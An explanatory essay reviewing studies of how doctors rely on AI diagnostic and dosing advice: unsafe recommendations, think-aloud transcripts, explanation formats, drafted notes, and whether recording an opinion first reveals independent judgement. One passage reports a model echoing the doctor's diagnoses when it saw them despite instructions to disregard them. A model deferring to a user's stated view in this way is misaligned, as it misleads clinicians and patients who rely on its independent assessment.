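However, a doctor can stop a recommendation and still be influenced by it. After seeing the AI's doses, the doctors changed their own in 46% of trials, and the weight they gave the advice didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. They changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice than after safe advice (40 millilitres an hour, against 80), but changed their doses of the blood-pressure drug more (0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.01). The unsafe doses were further from normal practice, so even a small weight could change a prescription noticeably.

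Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that the doctors' eyes settled on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Four explanations appeared beside it, including a list of the patient details that had counted most and some influential examples from the AI's training. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in the unsafe cases and 75 in the safe ones, a difference that could be chance in such a small group. The researchers also report that the doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor any more often after unsafe advice.

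The doctors may have checked the advice before rejecting it. They had examined the patient a few minutes earlier and already chosen a dose, so a glance may have been enough to see that an extreme dose was wrong. The explanations couldn't have helped much, because each patient's were identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe. The doctors nevertheless rated the explanations' usefulness at 3.2 out of 4 on average, and they hadn't looked more at the ones they rated as more useful.

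### Why the results differ

The last column of this table isn't a ranking, because the experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | First answer recorded? | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | Plausible misreadings of X-rays | No | About 10–15 minutes for the whole study | Radiologists accepted about 50%, other doctors about 62% |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations | No | 75 minutes for six cases | First-choice diagnoses right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% with error-free advice |
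| Rosbach and colleagues | A real program's miscounts | Yes, two weeks before | Ten seconds for half the images | 7% of all estimates went from right to wrong |
| Festor and colleagues | Extreme doses | Yes, just before | No time pressure | Doctors failed to stop 17% |

The rates probably differ in large part because some errors were more obvious than others. Nagendran et al. deliberately chose extreme doses for the intensive-care study, and when they tested the cases on colleagues, there was 93% agreement about which recommendations were safe. The wrong X-ray diagnoses came with invented findings to make them believable. In that experiment, doctors resisted the wrong advice well on some X-rays and badly on others. An 80% pneumonia score for a patient who really has heart failure is much closer to a plausible misreading than to an extreme dose.

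Experienced doctors are less likely than inexperienced ones to adopt an algorithm's wrong answer, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a simulated AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The AI's first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, medical students and the least experienced doctors were the most likely to follow wrong advice. The junior doctors in intensive care wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for senior doctors, which partly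 made up for their inexperience.

Being rushed made the pathologists rely more on the program, and the effort of disagreeing may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra work. These people weren't doctors making diagnoses, but the same thing could easily happen if a hospital's software lets a doctor accept a diagnosis with one click and requires a written reason for rejecting it.

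The intensive-care doctors may have done so well because they had already committed to an answer and could compare the AI's with it. But they also faced the most blatant errors and had no time pressure, so we can't tell from their results which of these mattered. Only experiments that vary just whether doctors answer before or after seeing the AI's answer can isolate the effect of answering first.

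Specialists can also rely too little on an algorithm. In a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied mainly on themselves and made little use of the AI, whether it was right or wrong. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts this with its own pilot study, in which a group consisting mostly of nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Of the 57 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, ten described over-reliance or related biases, while others described clinicians who dismissed alerts or trusted the AI too little.

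### From a group's rate to one doctor's decision

Suppose a medical board learns that the software was wrong about the breathless patient and that the doctor accepted its answer. If an expert witness then testifies that radiologists accept about half of the wrong diagnoses they see, the board still can't infer a 50% chance that this doctor never assessed the patient.

A rate of 50%, like an average weight of advice, can result from very different behaviour. Half of all doctors might copy everything while the other half copy nothing, or every doctor might check every film carefully and still miss half the errors. In the second case, all the doctors would have carried out a critical review but not been good enough at spotting mistakes, which is a different failing from copying and might call for a different response from the board.

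It is also hard to tell from these experiments which doctors are careful and which are careless. Gaube and colleagues call doctors "susceptible" if they accepted all the wrong advice they were given, but each doctor saw only two wrong diagnoses. If every radiologist had had the same 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would have rejected both and 25% neither. In the study, 28% rejected both and 28% rejected neither. Radiologists may well differ in how readily they follow advice, but many of the "susceptible" ones could be typical radiologists who happened to miss both errors.

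Rejecting a wrong answer also doesn't prove that a doctor judged the case independently. In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on average than the others. A red light may have led some of them to re-examine the case, but others may have rejected the diagnosis just because the light was red, and so followed the other models instead of ChatGPT.

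A hospital could test one doctor by planting errors in that doctor's practice cases over several months. A doctor who accepts half of all wrong answers has a 25% chance of rejecting two in a row but only about a 0.1% chance of rejecting ten, so rejecting all ten would be strong evidence of good habits. However, the board is asking about one patient on one night, when the same doctor might have been eleven hours into a shift and accepted the 80% without question.

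## Where the reasons doctors give come from

Researchers can learn more about a single decision by asking doctors to think aloud as they make it. The transcript shows, at least roughly, which reasons a doctor mentioned before reacting to the software's answer and which came later. In the pneumonia case, the doctor may have considered the fever, the white cell count and the shadow before seeing the 80%, looked for them afterwards to support it, or repeated them from an explanation on the screen.

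### Thinking aloud over lung scans

Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, recorded 47 medical students and recently qualified doctors as they decided whether three patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. Participants saw the first patient's CT scan without advice. For the other two patients, a supposed AI's diagnosis appeared on the same screen as the scan and a table of lung measurements. The researchers had told everyone that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was wrong about one of the two patients. The scan and measurements always pointed to the correct diagnosis, so anyone who justified a wrong diagnosis was contradicting the evidence in front of them.

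The researchers found five patterns in the transcripts.

| Pattern | What the participant did | Main source of the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Agreed with the AI from the start | The scan and measurements, or the AI's verdict |
| Belief conformity | Disagreed with the AI, then sided with whichever they trusted more | Trust in themselves or in the AI |
| Self-justification | Went back over the evidence for their own first view | Their earlier assessment |
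| System-justification | Looked for evidence that the AI was right, or for what had misled it | A search after seeing the verdict |
| Active consideration | Checked both their own view and the AI's against the data | Their earlier assessment and a second look |

One participant read the AI's verdict of COPD aloud before looking at the scan of a healthy patient. The participant thought the base of the lungs looked fairly normal, but noticed some darker tissue further up, though much less than in the previous patient, and settled on a less severe case of COPD. Written down, this explanation would look like a description of the scan, but the transcript shows that the diagnosis came first and that the participant then interpreted a normal lung as mildly diseased, much as the doctor in the pneumonia case might have interpreted a smudge as a shadow.

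Another participant had already listed several signs of COPD when they noticed the AI's incorrect answer, "no COPD". They then decided that the patient had emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can occur with or without COPD. This diagnosis was consistent with both the signs they had listed and the AI's answer. They had found real abnormalities without help, but changed their conclusion to fit the advice.

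People also searched for reasons to reject the advice. One participant decided that a single lung density value must have caused the AI's error, and another that the program had missed emphysema because the image had rendered badly. Both were right to reject the advice, but the image had rendered properly and all the measurements supported the correct diagnosis. They could have dismissed correct advice in the same way. A doctor who overrules the software and explains why it went wrong may be rationalising too.

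Participants' confidence didn't indicate which of them had checked. Confidence ratings averaged 3.34 among those who explained the AI's verdict away and 3.30 among those who weighed both sides. The average was much lower, at 1.81, among those who simply sided with the AI. These averages come from only 86 decisions divided among several patterns, so the exact figures matter little.

Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 experienced radiologists. Unlike some of the novices, none of them based their diagnosis on the AI's advice from the start. But they were more likely than the novices to look for a diagnosis that fitted both their own findings and the advice, perhaps because specialists know more diagnoses that could fit. If so, experience protects doctors from copying the AI outright, but also makes it easier for them to find respectable reasons for moving towards its advice.

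### Taking part of the advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a similar study in which 24 intensive-care clinicians chose treatments for four patients with sepsis, using real hospital data. They had AI recommendations for three of the patients. The researchers deliberately chose cases in which the AI's advice differed from usual practice.

Seven clinicians ignored the AI, and their transcripts showed no influence from it on any of their 21 decisions. Most of them had made up their minds before looking at the recommendation, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Assistance of AI in the decision-making process of clinicians in intensive care* (2023). Two relied on the AI for at least part of every decision. Three considered each recommendation and accepted or rejected it whole, and they tended to accept it when they were unsure. The remaining twelve negotiated, accepting some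 parts of the advice and not others, but half of their decisions showed no visible influence from the AI.

When clinicians negotiate with an AI's advice, the reasons for a single treatment plan can come from several sources. One clinician was going to follow the AI's advice to start a drug that raises blood pressure, then reread the data, noticed that the patient hadn't received any fluids, and decided to give some as well. A note justifying both treatments by the patient's condition would be accurate, but wouldn't show that the AI suggested the drug and the clinician added the fluids.

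Another clinician planned to restart a blood-pressure drug until a chart showed that few clinicians had done so for similar patients. The clinician gave fluids instead, and remarked that the patient's blood pressure was low and falling. That was a good reason to act, but the clinician already knew this when planning to give the drug. The chart changed the plan, so this clinician, like the doctor who cites a fever that was already there at 30%, could give a true reason that doesn't explain the change.

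Sometimes the AI supplies only the idea, and the doctor supplies the reasons for it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 doctors in specialist training thought aloud about four complicated sepsis cases, three of them with some form of AI display. For one patient, every version of the display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display for this patient, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine did. Only one of the six doctors without a display considered them. One doctor said they "wouldn't necessarily have thought about" diuretics, then pointed out that the patient had taken in much more fluid than he had lost and that his breathing was getting worse.

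This doctor took the reasons from the chart and was open about where the idea came from. By the earlier definitions, the decision probably fails the counterfactual test, but the evidence for the decision is the doctor's own. In the medical record, the doctor could easily appear to have reached it alone.

Some doctors found that the AI's information confirmed their existing plans, while others adapted its plan to their own practice, for example by waiting to see how the patient responded to fluids before adding a drug. Occasionally the information replaced their initial thinking. Some doctors who were surprised by a recommendation found new justifications for it and ended up agreeing. But looking for reasons after a surprise also led to some useful clinical thinking. One doctor couldn't see why the AI predicted that a patient would do best without fluids or blood-pressure drugs, then realised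 that a sedative might be causing her low blood pressure. The doctor still gave some fluids, but planned to stop treatment if she improved. Another doctor, while working out why they disagreed with the AI, arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease.

A reason that a doctor thinks of after seeing the advice can therefore be a discovery or an excuse. Someone can check the idea about the sedative by finding out whether the patient was receiving it and whether her blood pressure rose when the dose fell.

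### What a transcript leaves out

Thinking aloud records only what people notice and can put into words. When *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* describes clinicians as uninfluenced, it means that nothing in their transcripts suggested an influence. In three of the 21 decisions in that group, the clinician never mentioned the recommendation. They may not have read it, or it may have swayed them slightly without their noticing.

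The AI may also have influenced clinicians in ways that their agreement with it wouldn't show. Clinicians made the same choice as most of the senior doctors in 63% of decisions without the AI and 50% with it. When they departed from the seniors' choice, they rarely adopted the AI's full recommendation. The drop could be due to chance, but it could also mean that the AI unsettled some clinicians without persuading them.

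Researchers also have to interpret what people say. Jussupow and colleagues give one transcript as an example of the AI confirming a participant's own reading of the data. But the participant first mentioned that the AI had suggested COPD, and said "I would have already said it was COPD" only after going through the scan and the measurements. That may be true, but someone would say the same thing if the AI's verdict had influenced how they read the scan and the measurements.

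Having to talk may also change how doctors think. A doctor has more reason to look at the ankles, and to say so, when a researcher is listening than at the end of a night shift when nobody is. Comparing doctors who saw the display with doctors who didn't avoids part of this problem. Few doctors thought of diuretics without the display, so the evidence that it prompted the idea doesn't depend on doctors noticing its influence. But the comparison group had only six doctors, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

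### Seeing the answer first

Having doctors assess a case before they see the AI's verdict is a more direct way to separate their own assessment from a later search for reasons to support that verdict. Jussupow and colleagues ran a second version of their experiment in which 21 novices assessed the scan and measurements before the AI's verdict appeared. Compared with novices who saw everything at once, fewer based their diagnosis on the verdict and more ignored it. The two groups' accuracy didn't detectably differ.

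A much larger experiment found that order affects practising doctors too. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public on images of skin conditions. The AI gave its prediction either alone or with an explanation, which could be a heat map, similar images or a few sentences from a language model. *Nature Medicine* published the study under a different title in August 2026.

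*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, reports that the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI's wrong advice came with a convincing rationale. But they deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when the suggestion came with a language model's explanation.

Xu thinks that a clinician who already has a diagnosis in mind checks the explanation against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This would account for the order effect, because a physician who sees the answer first has no diagnosis to check it against. But this is an interpretation of how people responded, and transcripts of physicians' thinking in both orders would test it better.

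A hospital that records the doctor's view before showing the software's answer will learn more about where the doctor's reasons came from, but it may lose some of the benefit of the software. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Doctors who have settled on an answer may resist good advice along with bad. In Jussupow's experiments, the experienced radiologists often ignored the AI when it was right.

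### Reasons supplied by the software

Explanations did not clearly help doctors catch the software's mistakes in an early test, although regulators and developers often expect them to. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure, much like the patient in the pneumonia case, had pneumonia, heart failure or COPD. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points when heat maps explained the predictions, but the difference could be due to chance.

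A heat map leaves the doctor to work out what the highlighted area means, whereas a language model gives its reasons in sentences that a doctor can repeat. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians use such tools on difficult written cases. The clinicians typed in detailed information about the patient, but then tended to scan the reply for one point that confirmed what they thought, and move on. They engaged more deeply when the tool played the part of a specialist who needed a formal clinical note. If the doctor in the pneumonia case used a chatbot like this, they might cite "raised white cell count" because they noticed it while scanning the reply.

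*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how written reasons affect people's answers. In the study, 257 medical students in China each answered 15 multiple-choice questions about which drug to prescribe. The students first said how likely they thought each option was to be right, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o and revised their answers. About half of them also saw the model's reasons.

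The reasons raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the recommendation was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The model was right 73.4% of the time, so the average effect was

0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

The explanations were therefore worth having overall. But they made the students more likely to follow the model whether or not it was right, which would be unexpected if the students had been using them to test its answer. They also made the students more certain when the model was wrong. Khanna and colleagues argue that a language model's reasons are equally fluent whether its answer is right or wrong, so readers who treat a well-argued answer as a sign of accuracy will be misled.

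All these students had recorded their own answer first, so answering first doesn't fully protect people from a persuasive explanation. Expressing the advice as probabilities, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another, didn't help either. When the model was wrong, adding reasons did more harm alongside probabilities (6.6 points) than alongside a plain recommendation (3.1 points). This is worrying for software that shows a probability with an explanation, although exam questions contain everything needed to answer them and the students had no patient to examine.

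Practising radiologists diagnosed more accurately with one format of explanation, step-by-step reasoning from a language model. Spitzer and colleagues asked 101 radiologists in the US to diagnose 20 cases from a short description and images. Some worked alone. The others saw a language model's output, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the radiologists working alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

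Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors. When the model's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the basic output. With the list, they gave the model's top diagnosis 80.0% of the time. Asking the model to reason step by step also made it more accurate (80%, against 75% for the basic output), which would have helped anyone who followed it. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after statistical adjustment for the model's correctness, but it had no significant benefit in cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

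Errors in the model's reasoning also did little to reduce radiologists' agreement with it. When the model reached the right diagnosis through step-by-step reasoning that contained errors, radiologists agreed with it 94.0% of the time, compared with 90.8% when the reasoning was sound. Many would have made the same diagnosis unaided, and the two figures come from different cases. Still, a radiologist who later repeated the model's argument could well repeat an error they hadn't noticed.

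By contrast, Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians in the dermatology experiment did best when they saw only the AI's prediction, and that the language model's explanations improved their accuracy least. The two experiments involved different specialties, tasks and explanations, so neither settles whether doctors in general benefit from being given reasons. Nor does either show that doctors who agree with an explanation have checked it.

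### Knowledge that the software doesn't have

An on-screen explanation can also draw attention away from what only the doctor knows. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 online participants played hiring managers. At first, the participants and the AI saw the same ratings of each candidate's education and experience. Later, the participants also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI couldn't see it. Everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change it.

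The extra rating raised the accuracy of final decisions by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, and by 15.0 points among those who also saw a long version of its reasoning. A short version reduced the gain almost as much. People still used what they knew, but it helped them less after they read an argument that left it out.

In the pneumonia case, the swollen ankles may be knowledge of this kind. A doctor who reads a fluent paragraph about fever, white cells and a shadow may give less thought to the ankles because they aren't in it. Then both the decision and the later explanation will be based on the evidence the program selected. Hiring decisions based on three ratings are far simpler than diagnosis, and Chen and colleagues accept that experts might be more resistant, or less resistant if the AI uses the authoritative jargon of their field.

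Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should stop offering doctors this kind of displayed reasoning as an explanation. Their paper is an argument rather than an experiment. They think text laid out as a series of thoughts makes a program seem to understand the case, and that people defer to the program if they also believe it knows more than they do. They add that the displayed steps may not match how the program reached its answer.

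If the displayed steps did not influence the program's diagnosis, a doctor who repeats them to a medical board could be giving reasons that did not influence the doctor either. But the experiments do not justify discouraging displayed reasoning altogether, because the medical students gained more from explanations than they lost, and the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate group. Using the reasoning as a list of claims to check would be safer than treating it as an account of why anyone believed the diagnosis.

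### Notes drafted by software

When asked for an explanation, a doctor may be reading from a note that a program wrote. Tools called ambient scribes listen to the consultation and draft a note for the doctor to correct and sign.

When a scribe program drafts the note, it may choose the wording but still give the doctor's own reasons. If the doctor told the patient, "You have a fever and there's a shadow on your X-ray, so I think this is pneumonia," the program can report that reasoning in more formal language. If the doctor said only, "I'm going to treat you for pneumonia," a program with access to the chart could still write that the fever, white cell count and X-ray were consistent with the diagnosis. The doctor may have reasoned that way, or may have thought only about the 80%. In either case, the doctor can easily sign the sentence because everything in it is true.

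How much a doctor edits a draft note can be a misleading measure of how much of the note is their own work. A doctor might leave a draft alone because it accurately records what they said, or because they didn't read it. Another might rewrite half of it to shorten the sentences without questioning the diagnosis. A change of a few words can be more informative. A doctor who changes "no leg swelling" to "both ankles swollen, heart failure considered" has compared the draft with the patient.

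A doctor who checks a drafted note carefully may still not notice that it gives a reason they never had. Errors of fact, such as the wrong drug or the wrong leg, are easier to catch because they conflict with something the doctor remembers, whereas a plausible rationale for a decision already made does not. If the doctor reads the draft as Rahdari's clinicians read their chatbots' replies, one familiar finding may be enough for them to approve it. Lack and colleagues worry that the human's role is becoming that of a "signing authority", and drafted notes make it easy for doctors to take on that role.

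Hospitals could preserve some of the evidence by keeping the first draft and the recording with the signed note. A reviewer could then see whether the doctor had mentioned the shadow during the consultation, added it to the draft, or just left it in. From the signed note alone, a reviewer couldn't tell who wrote "shadow, lower right".

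## What an explanation proves about the judgement behind it

The pneumonia doctor who gives a medical board an explanation may have assessed the case, either by judging it independently or by critically reviewing the software's answer. Alternatively, the doctor may have followed the software and found the reasons afterwards. A good explanation is evidence that the doctor assessed the case only if doctors who assess their patients are more likely to give one than doctors who just follow the software.

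### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours one possibility over another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | doctor assessed the case) / P(evidence | doctor followed the software)

Multiplying the odds before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose 90% of doctors who assessed the case can give a good explanation, and 80% of those who followed the software can too. Both figures are invented, but the second should be high because doctors who followed the software can still find the fever, the white cell count and the shadow in the chart. The ratio is 90/80 = 1.125. If the board thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, a good explanation moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.125:1, which raises the probability that the doctor assessed the case from 50% to about 53%.

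The board would learn more from a bad explanation. On the same figures, 10% of the doctors who assessed the case and 20% of the followers can't explain themselves well, so the ratio is 0.5 and the probability that the doctor assessed the case falls from 50% to 33%. Asking for explanations is therefore useful mainly for finding doctors who can't justify a decision at all.

Suppose the board gives the doctor a practice case with a planted wrong answer. If 80% of doctors who usually assess their cases reject it, and only 20% of habitual followers do (these figures are also invented), the ratio for a rejection is 4. A rejection would then raise the probability that the doctor usually assesses cases from 50% to 80%. The board would need about twelve unrelated pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 1.125, to get the same effect. Twelve findings in one note wouldn't count as unrelated, since a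 doctor who can look up one can look up the rest.

The board's initial estimate also matters. If it has reason to think that four in five doctors on that ward just follow the software, a good explanation raises the chance that this doctor assessed the patient from 20% to 22%, while rejecting the planted error raises it to 50%.

"Followed" implies no wrongdoing here. A doctor who deferred to a well-tested program for good reasons also followed it, and many doctors do something between following and judging independently, such as checking the film but not the ankles. The ratio helps the board work out what happened, but the board still has to decide whether it was acceptable.

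### Can readers tell the explanations apart?

Measuring the real percentages would be difficult because it requires knowing which doctors followed the software. But some evidence suggests that the ratio for a good explanation is close to 1.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors had a chatbot's help before they saw the patient. To check whether these doctors simply adopted the chatbot's assessments, the researchers tested whether a statistical classifier could tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors without the chatbot. The classifier did little better than chance, which the researchers call "compelling evidence" against direct adoption.

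The classifier's poor performance is decent evidence that doctors weren't pasting the chatbot's text into their notes. But a doctor who accepts a chatbot's diagnosis and then writes down the usual findings in the usual words will produce an ordinary note. Unless the chatbot's diagnoses differed systematically from the ones doctors would have made alone, the classifier would have performed poorly whether doctors ignored the chatbot or followed it closely.

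The ratio could even be below 1. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) ran two experiments in which 500 people planned events, such as a camping trip, with advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had secretly removed a key step from each piece of advice. People who sought or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check it thoroughly and missed important information. Getting the advice also made people more confident in themselves.

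Planning a camping trip isn't much like diagnosing pneumonia, and the people planning the trips weren't experts. But suppose that software which writes out its reasons enabled 95% of the doctors who followed it to give a good explanation, compared with 90% of doctors who assessed the case themselves. If there was a 50% chance that a doctor had assessed the case, hearing a good explanation would lower it to 49%.

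### Recording an opinion first

If the doctor entered an estimate at 2.10 a.m. and the software displayed its estimate of 80% at 2.12, the order is on record and doesn't depend on the doctor's memory. An entry of 78% would be strong evidence of an independent judgement. If the doctor had entered 30% and then prescribed antibiotics, the software probably influenced the decision, and the board would need other evidence of whether the doctor had reviewed its answer critically.

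Several experiments have tested what happens when doctors have to answer before seeing an AI's answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers along with the X-rays. The other eight gave their own answers before seeing the AI's and could then revise them.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave written cases to 70 US doctors. Some read a customised GPT-4's analysis before answering. The others answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted their answers into the AI and could change them after seeing its response.

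| Experiment and measure | Doctors answered first | Doctors saw the AI's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues: accuracy | 90% | 91% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: agreement with the AI | 89% | 91% |
| Fogliato and colleagues: average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Everett and colleagues: overall score | 82% | 85% |
| Everett and colleagues: average time per case | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

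The vets' figures barely differ by order, but agreement was high either way because most of the 33 findings were absent from most of the dogs. The software's flags give a better measure of the order's effect. A red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at least 60% likely. Findings rated 58% and 62% are barely different, yet radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start identified 20% of the findings just below 60% and 48% of those just above it. For radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers, the figures were 25% and 40%, so the flag seems to have influenced them much less.

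Answering first also made the vets reluctant to change their answers. They changed only 70 of 10,560, about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI, at 94% accuracy, was more accurate than they were, so they rejected a lot of correct advice. On the findings that experts tend to agree about, they were slightly more accurate than the other group when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and slightly less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). They also found the AI useful for only 17% of images, against 36% in the other group.

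In the trial by Everett and colleagues, seeing the AI first did no detectable harm. Doctors who saw it first and those who saw it later both beat the 75% that doctors scored with ordinary resources. The three-point gap between the two groups could be chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, which is less likely to be chance. However, the AI scored 87% by itself and the researchers planted no errors, so relying on it carried little risk. A less accurate AI might have reversed the result.

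The nature of the task and the doctor's willingness to revise also seem to matter. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians thought aloud while making diagnoses, and those who received the AI's advice after an initial diagnosis were the most accurate. They reviewed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad. Unlike the vets, they benefited considerably from correct advice that contradicted them.

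*The Devil's Advocate* describes an experiment in which 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors) diagnosed swallowing disorders from videos. Answering before seeing the AI's answer helped them in cases of medium difficulty but could make them less accurate in hard ones. The researchers think that senior doctors resist an AI that contradicts a judgement they have just made because the contradiction threatens their standing as experts. Showing the AI's answer alongside the video reduced this resistance but risked automation bias in simple cases.

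Answering first probably takes only a little longer. When Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, answering first took 92 seconds longer per case, which matters in an emergency department but not in most clinics.

Those six doctors show how the procedure can fail. They sometimes pasted in the case description without their own answers. The vets had to estimate how likely each finding was, and about three quarters of their estimates were 0%, which was where the slider started. Many of these may have been real estimates, since most findings were absent, but some vets may not have bothered to move the slider. On a busy ward, a doctor could type "pneumonia?" for every breathless patient, or ask a chatbot on a phone before entering a "first" opinion. An auditor could spot the repeated entries, but couldn't easily detect the use of a chatbot.

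The record also loses some of its value if the AI sees it. In a sample of 58 cases from the same trial, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when the AI had seen the doctor's answers, despite instructions to disregard them, and 3% when it hadn't. Lopez and colleagues found that newer models resisted a misleading clinician better if the prompt said that the clinician was unsure. A simpler remedy is to withhold the doctor's opinion from the AI until it has answered.

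Even a genuine first opinion doesn't show that the doctor reviewed the AI's answer properly. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues also gave their own estimates first, but they then moved about halfway towards the program's estimate, whether that made theirs more accurate or less.

### Details that are harder to add afterwards

Without a timed record, some parts of an explanation are still better evidence of independent judgement than others. In the pneumonia case, the software had the blood tests and the X-ray but no information about the patient's ankles, which a doctor normally has to go to the bedside to examine. If half of the doctors who assessed the patient mention the ankles, and only 10% of those who just followed the software do, then a doctor who assessed the patient is five times as likely to mention them.

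That ratio would fall sharply if the hospital's note template inserted "no leg swelling" into every examination. A specific observation, such as swelling up to mid-shin that is worse on the left, is harder to produce by accident, and a colleague can check it the same day. Even so, a specific observation shows only that the doctor examined the patient. The GPs in Plymouth showed that doctors can look at a fact and report it even when it didn't affect their decision.

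Reasons against the chosen diagnosis are also informative, because a doctor who only wants support for pneumonia needn't look for them. "Heart failure considered, but the neck veins are flat and the ultrasound shows no fluid" suggests that the doctor took the alternative seriously. But the trial by Everett and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Doctors had to list evidence for and against each diagnosis, and marks for this differed by only about 0.4 percentage points between those who had seen the AI first and those who had not. Their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps differed by 8.9 points. So the quality of the written evidence barely reflected whether doctors had seen the AI first.

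The system in that trial also displayed its own criticism of each diagnosis, so doctors could have taken the counterarguments from the screen. If a hospital required a sentence about alternatives, doctors would probably soon be routinely adding a stock sentence such as "heart failure considered and thought unlikely" to their notes.

A doctor can also state what would have changed the decision. "I wouldn't have prescribed if the film had been clear" applies to other patients too, so a reviewer can compare it with what the doctor did for other breathless patients who had high scores and clear films. Such statements are easy to invent afterwards, and even a sincere doctor may be wrong about the policy they actually follow. They are much more convincing when the doctor makes them before knowing the result. Suppose the note reads "stop antibiotics if tomorrow's scan shows no pneumonia", the scan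 shows none, and the doctor stops. A doctor who was just following the algorithm would be less likely to write that condition or keep to it. However, a doctor could make this evidence worthless by always choosing a condition that almost never occurs.

### Making doctors reflect

Some designers try to make doctors think for themselves by changing what the software shows, an approach called cognitive forcing. Sivaraman and colleagues tested two versions in their sepsis experiment. Instead of a single recommended treatment, some doctors saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid.

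Physicians who saw a plain recommendation made a top-rated choice in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.9% for those shown options to consider and 42.9% for those shown options to avoid. Only the difference between 56.3% and 42.9% was clearly more than chance. Leaving the final choice to the physician didn't prevent over-reliance. When the AI's warnings were poor, physicians chose the treatments it warned against only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians.

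The physicians' comments suggest why. One found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and many of those shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead. Sivaraman and colleagues think the more complicated displays drew physicians' attention away from the patient, whereas some physicians who disagreed with a single recommendation went back and reassessed the case.

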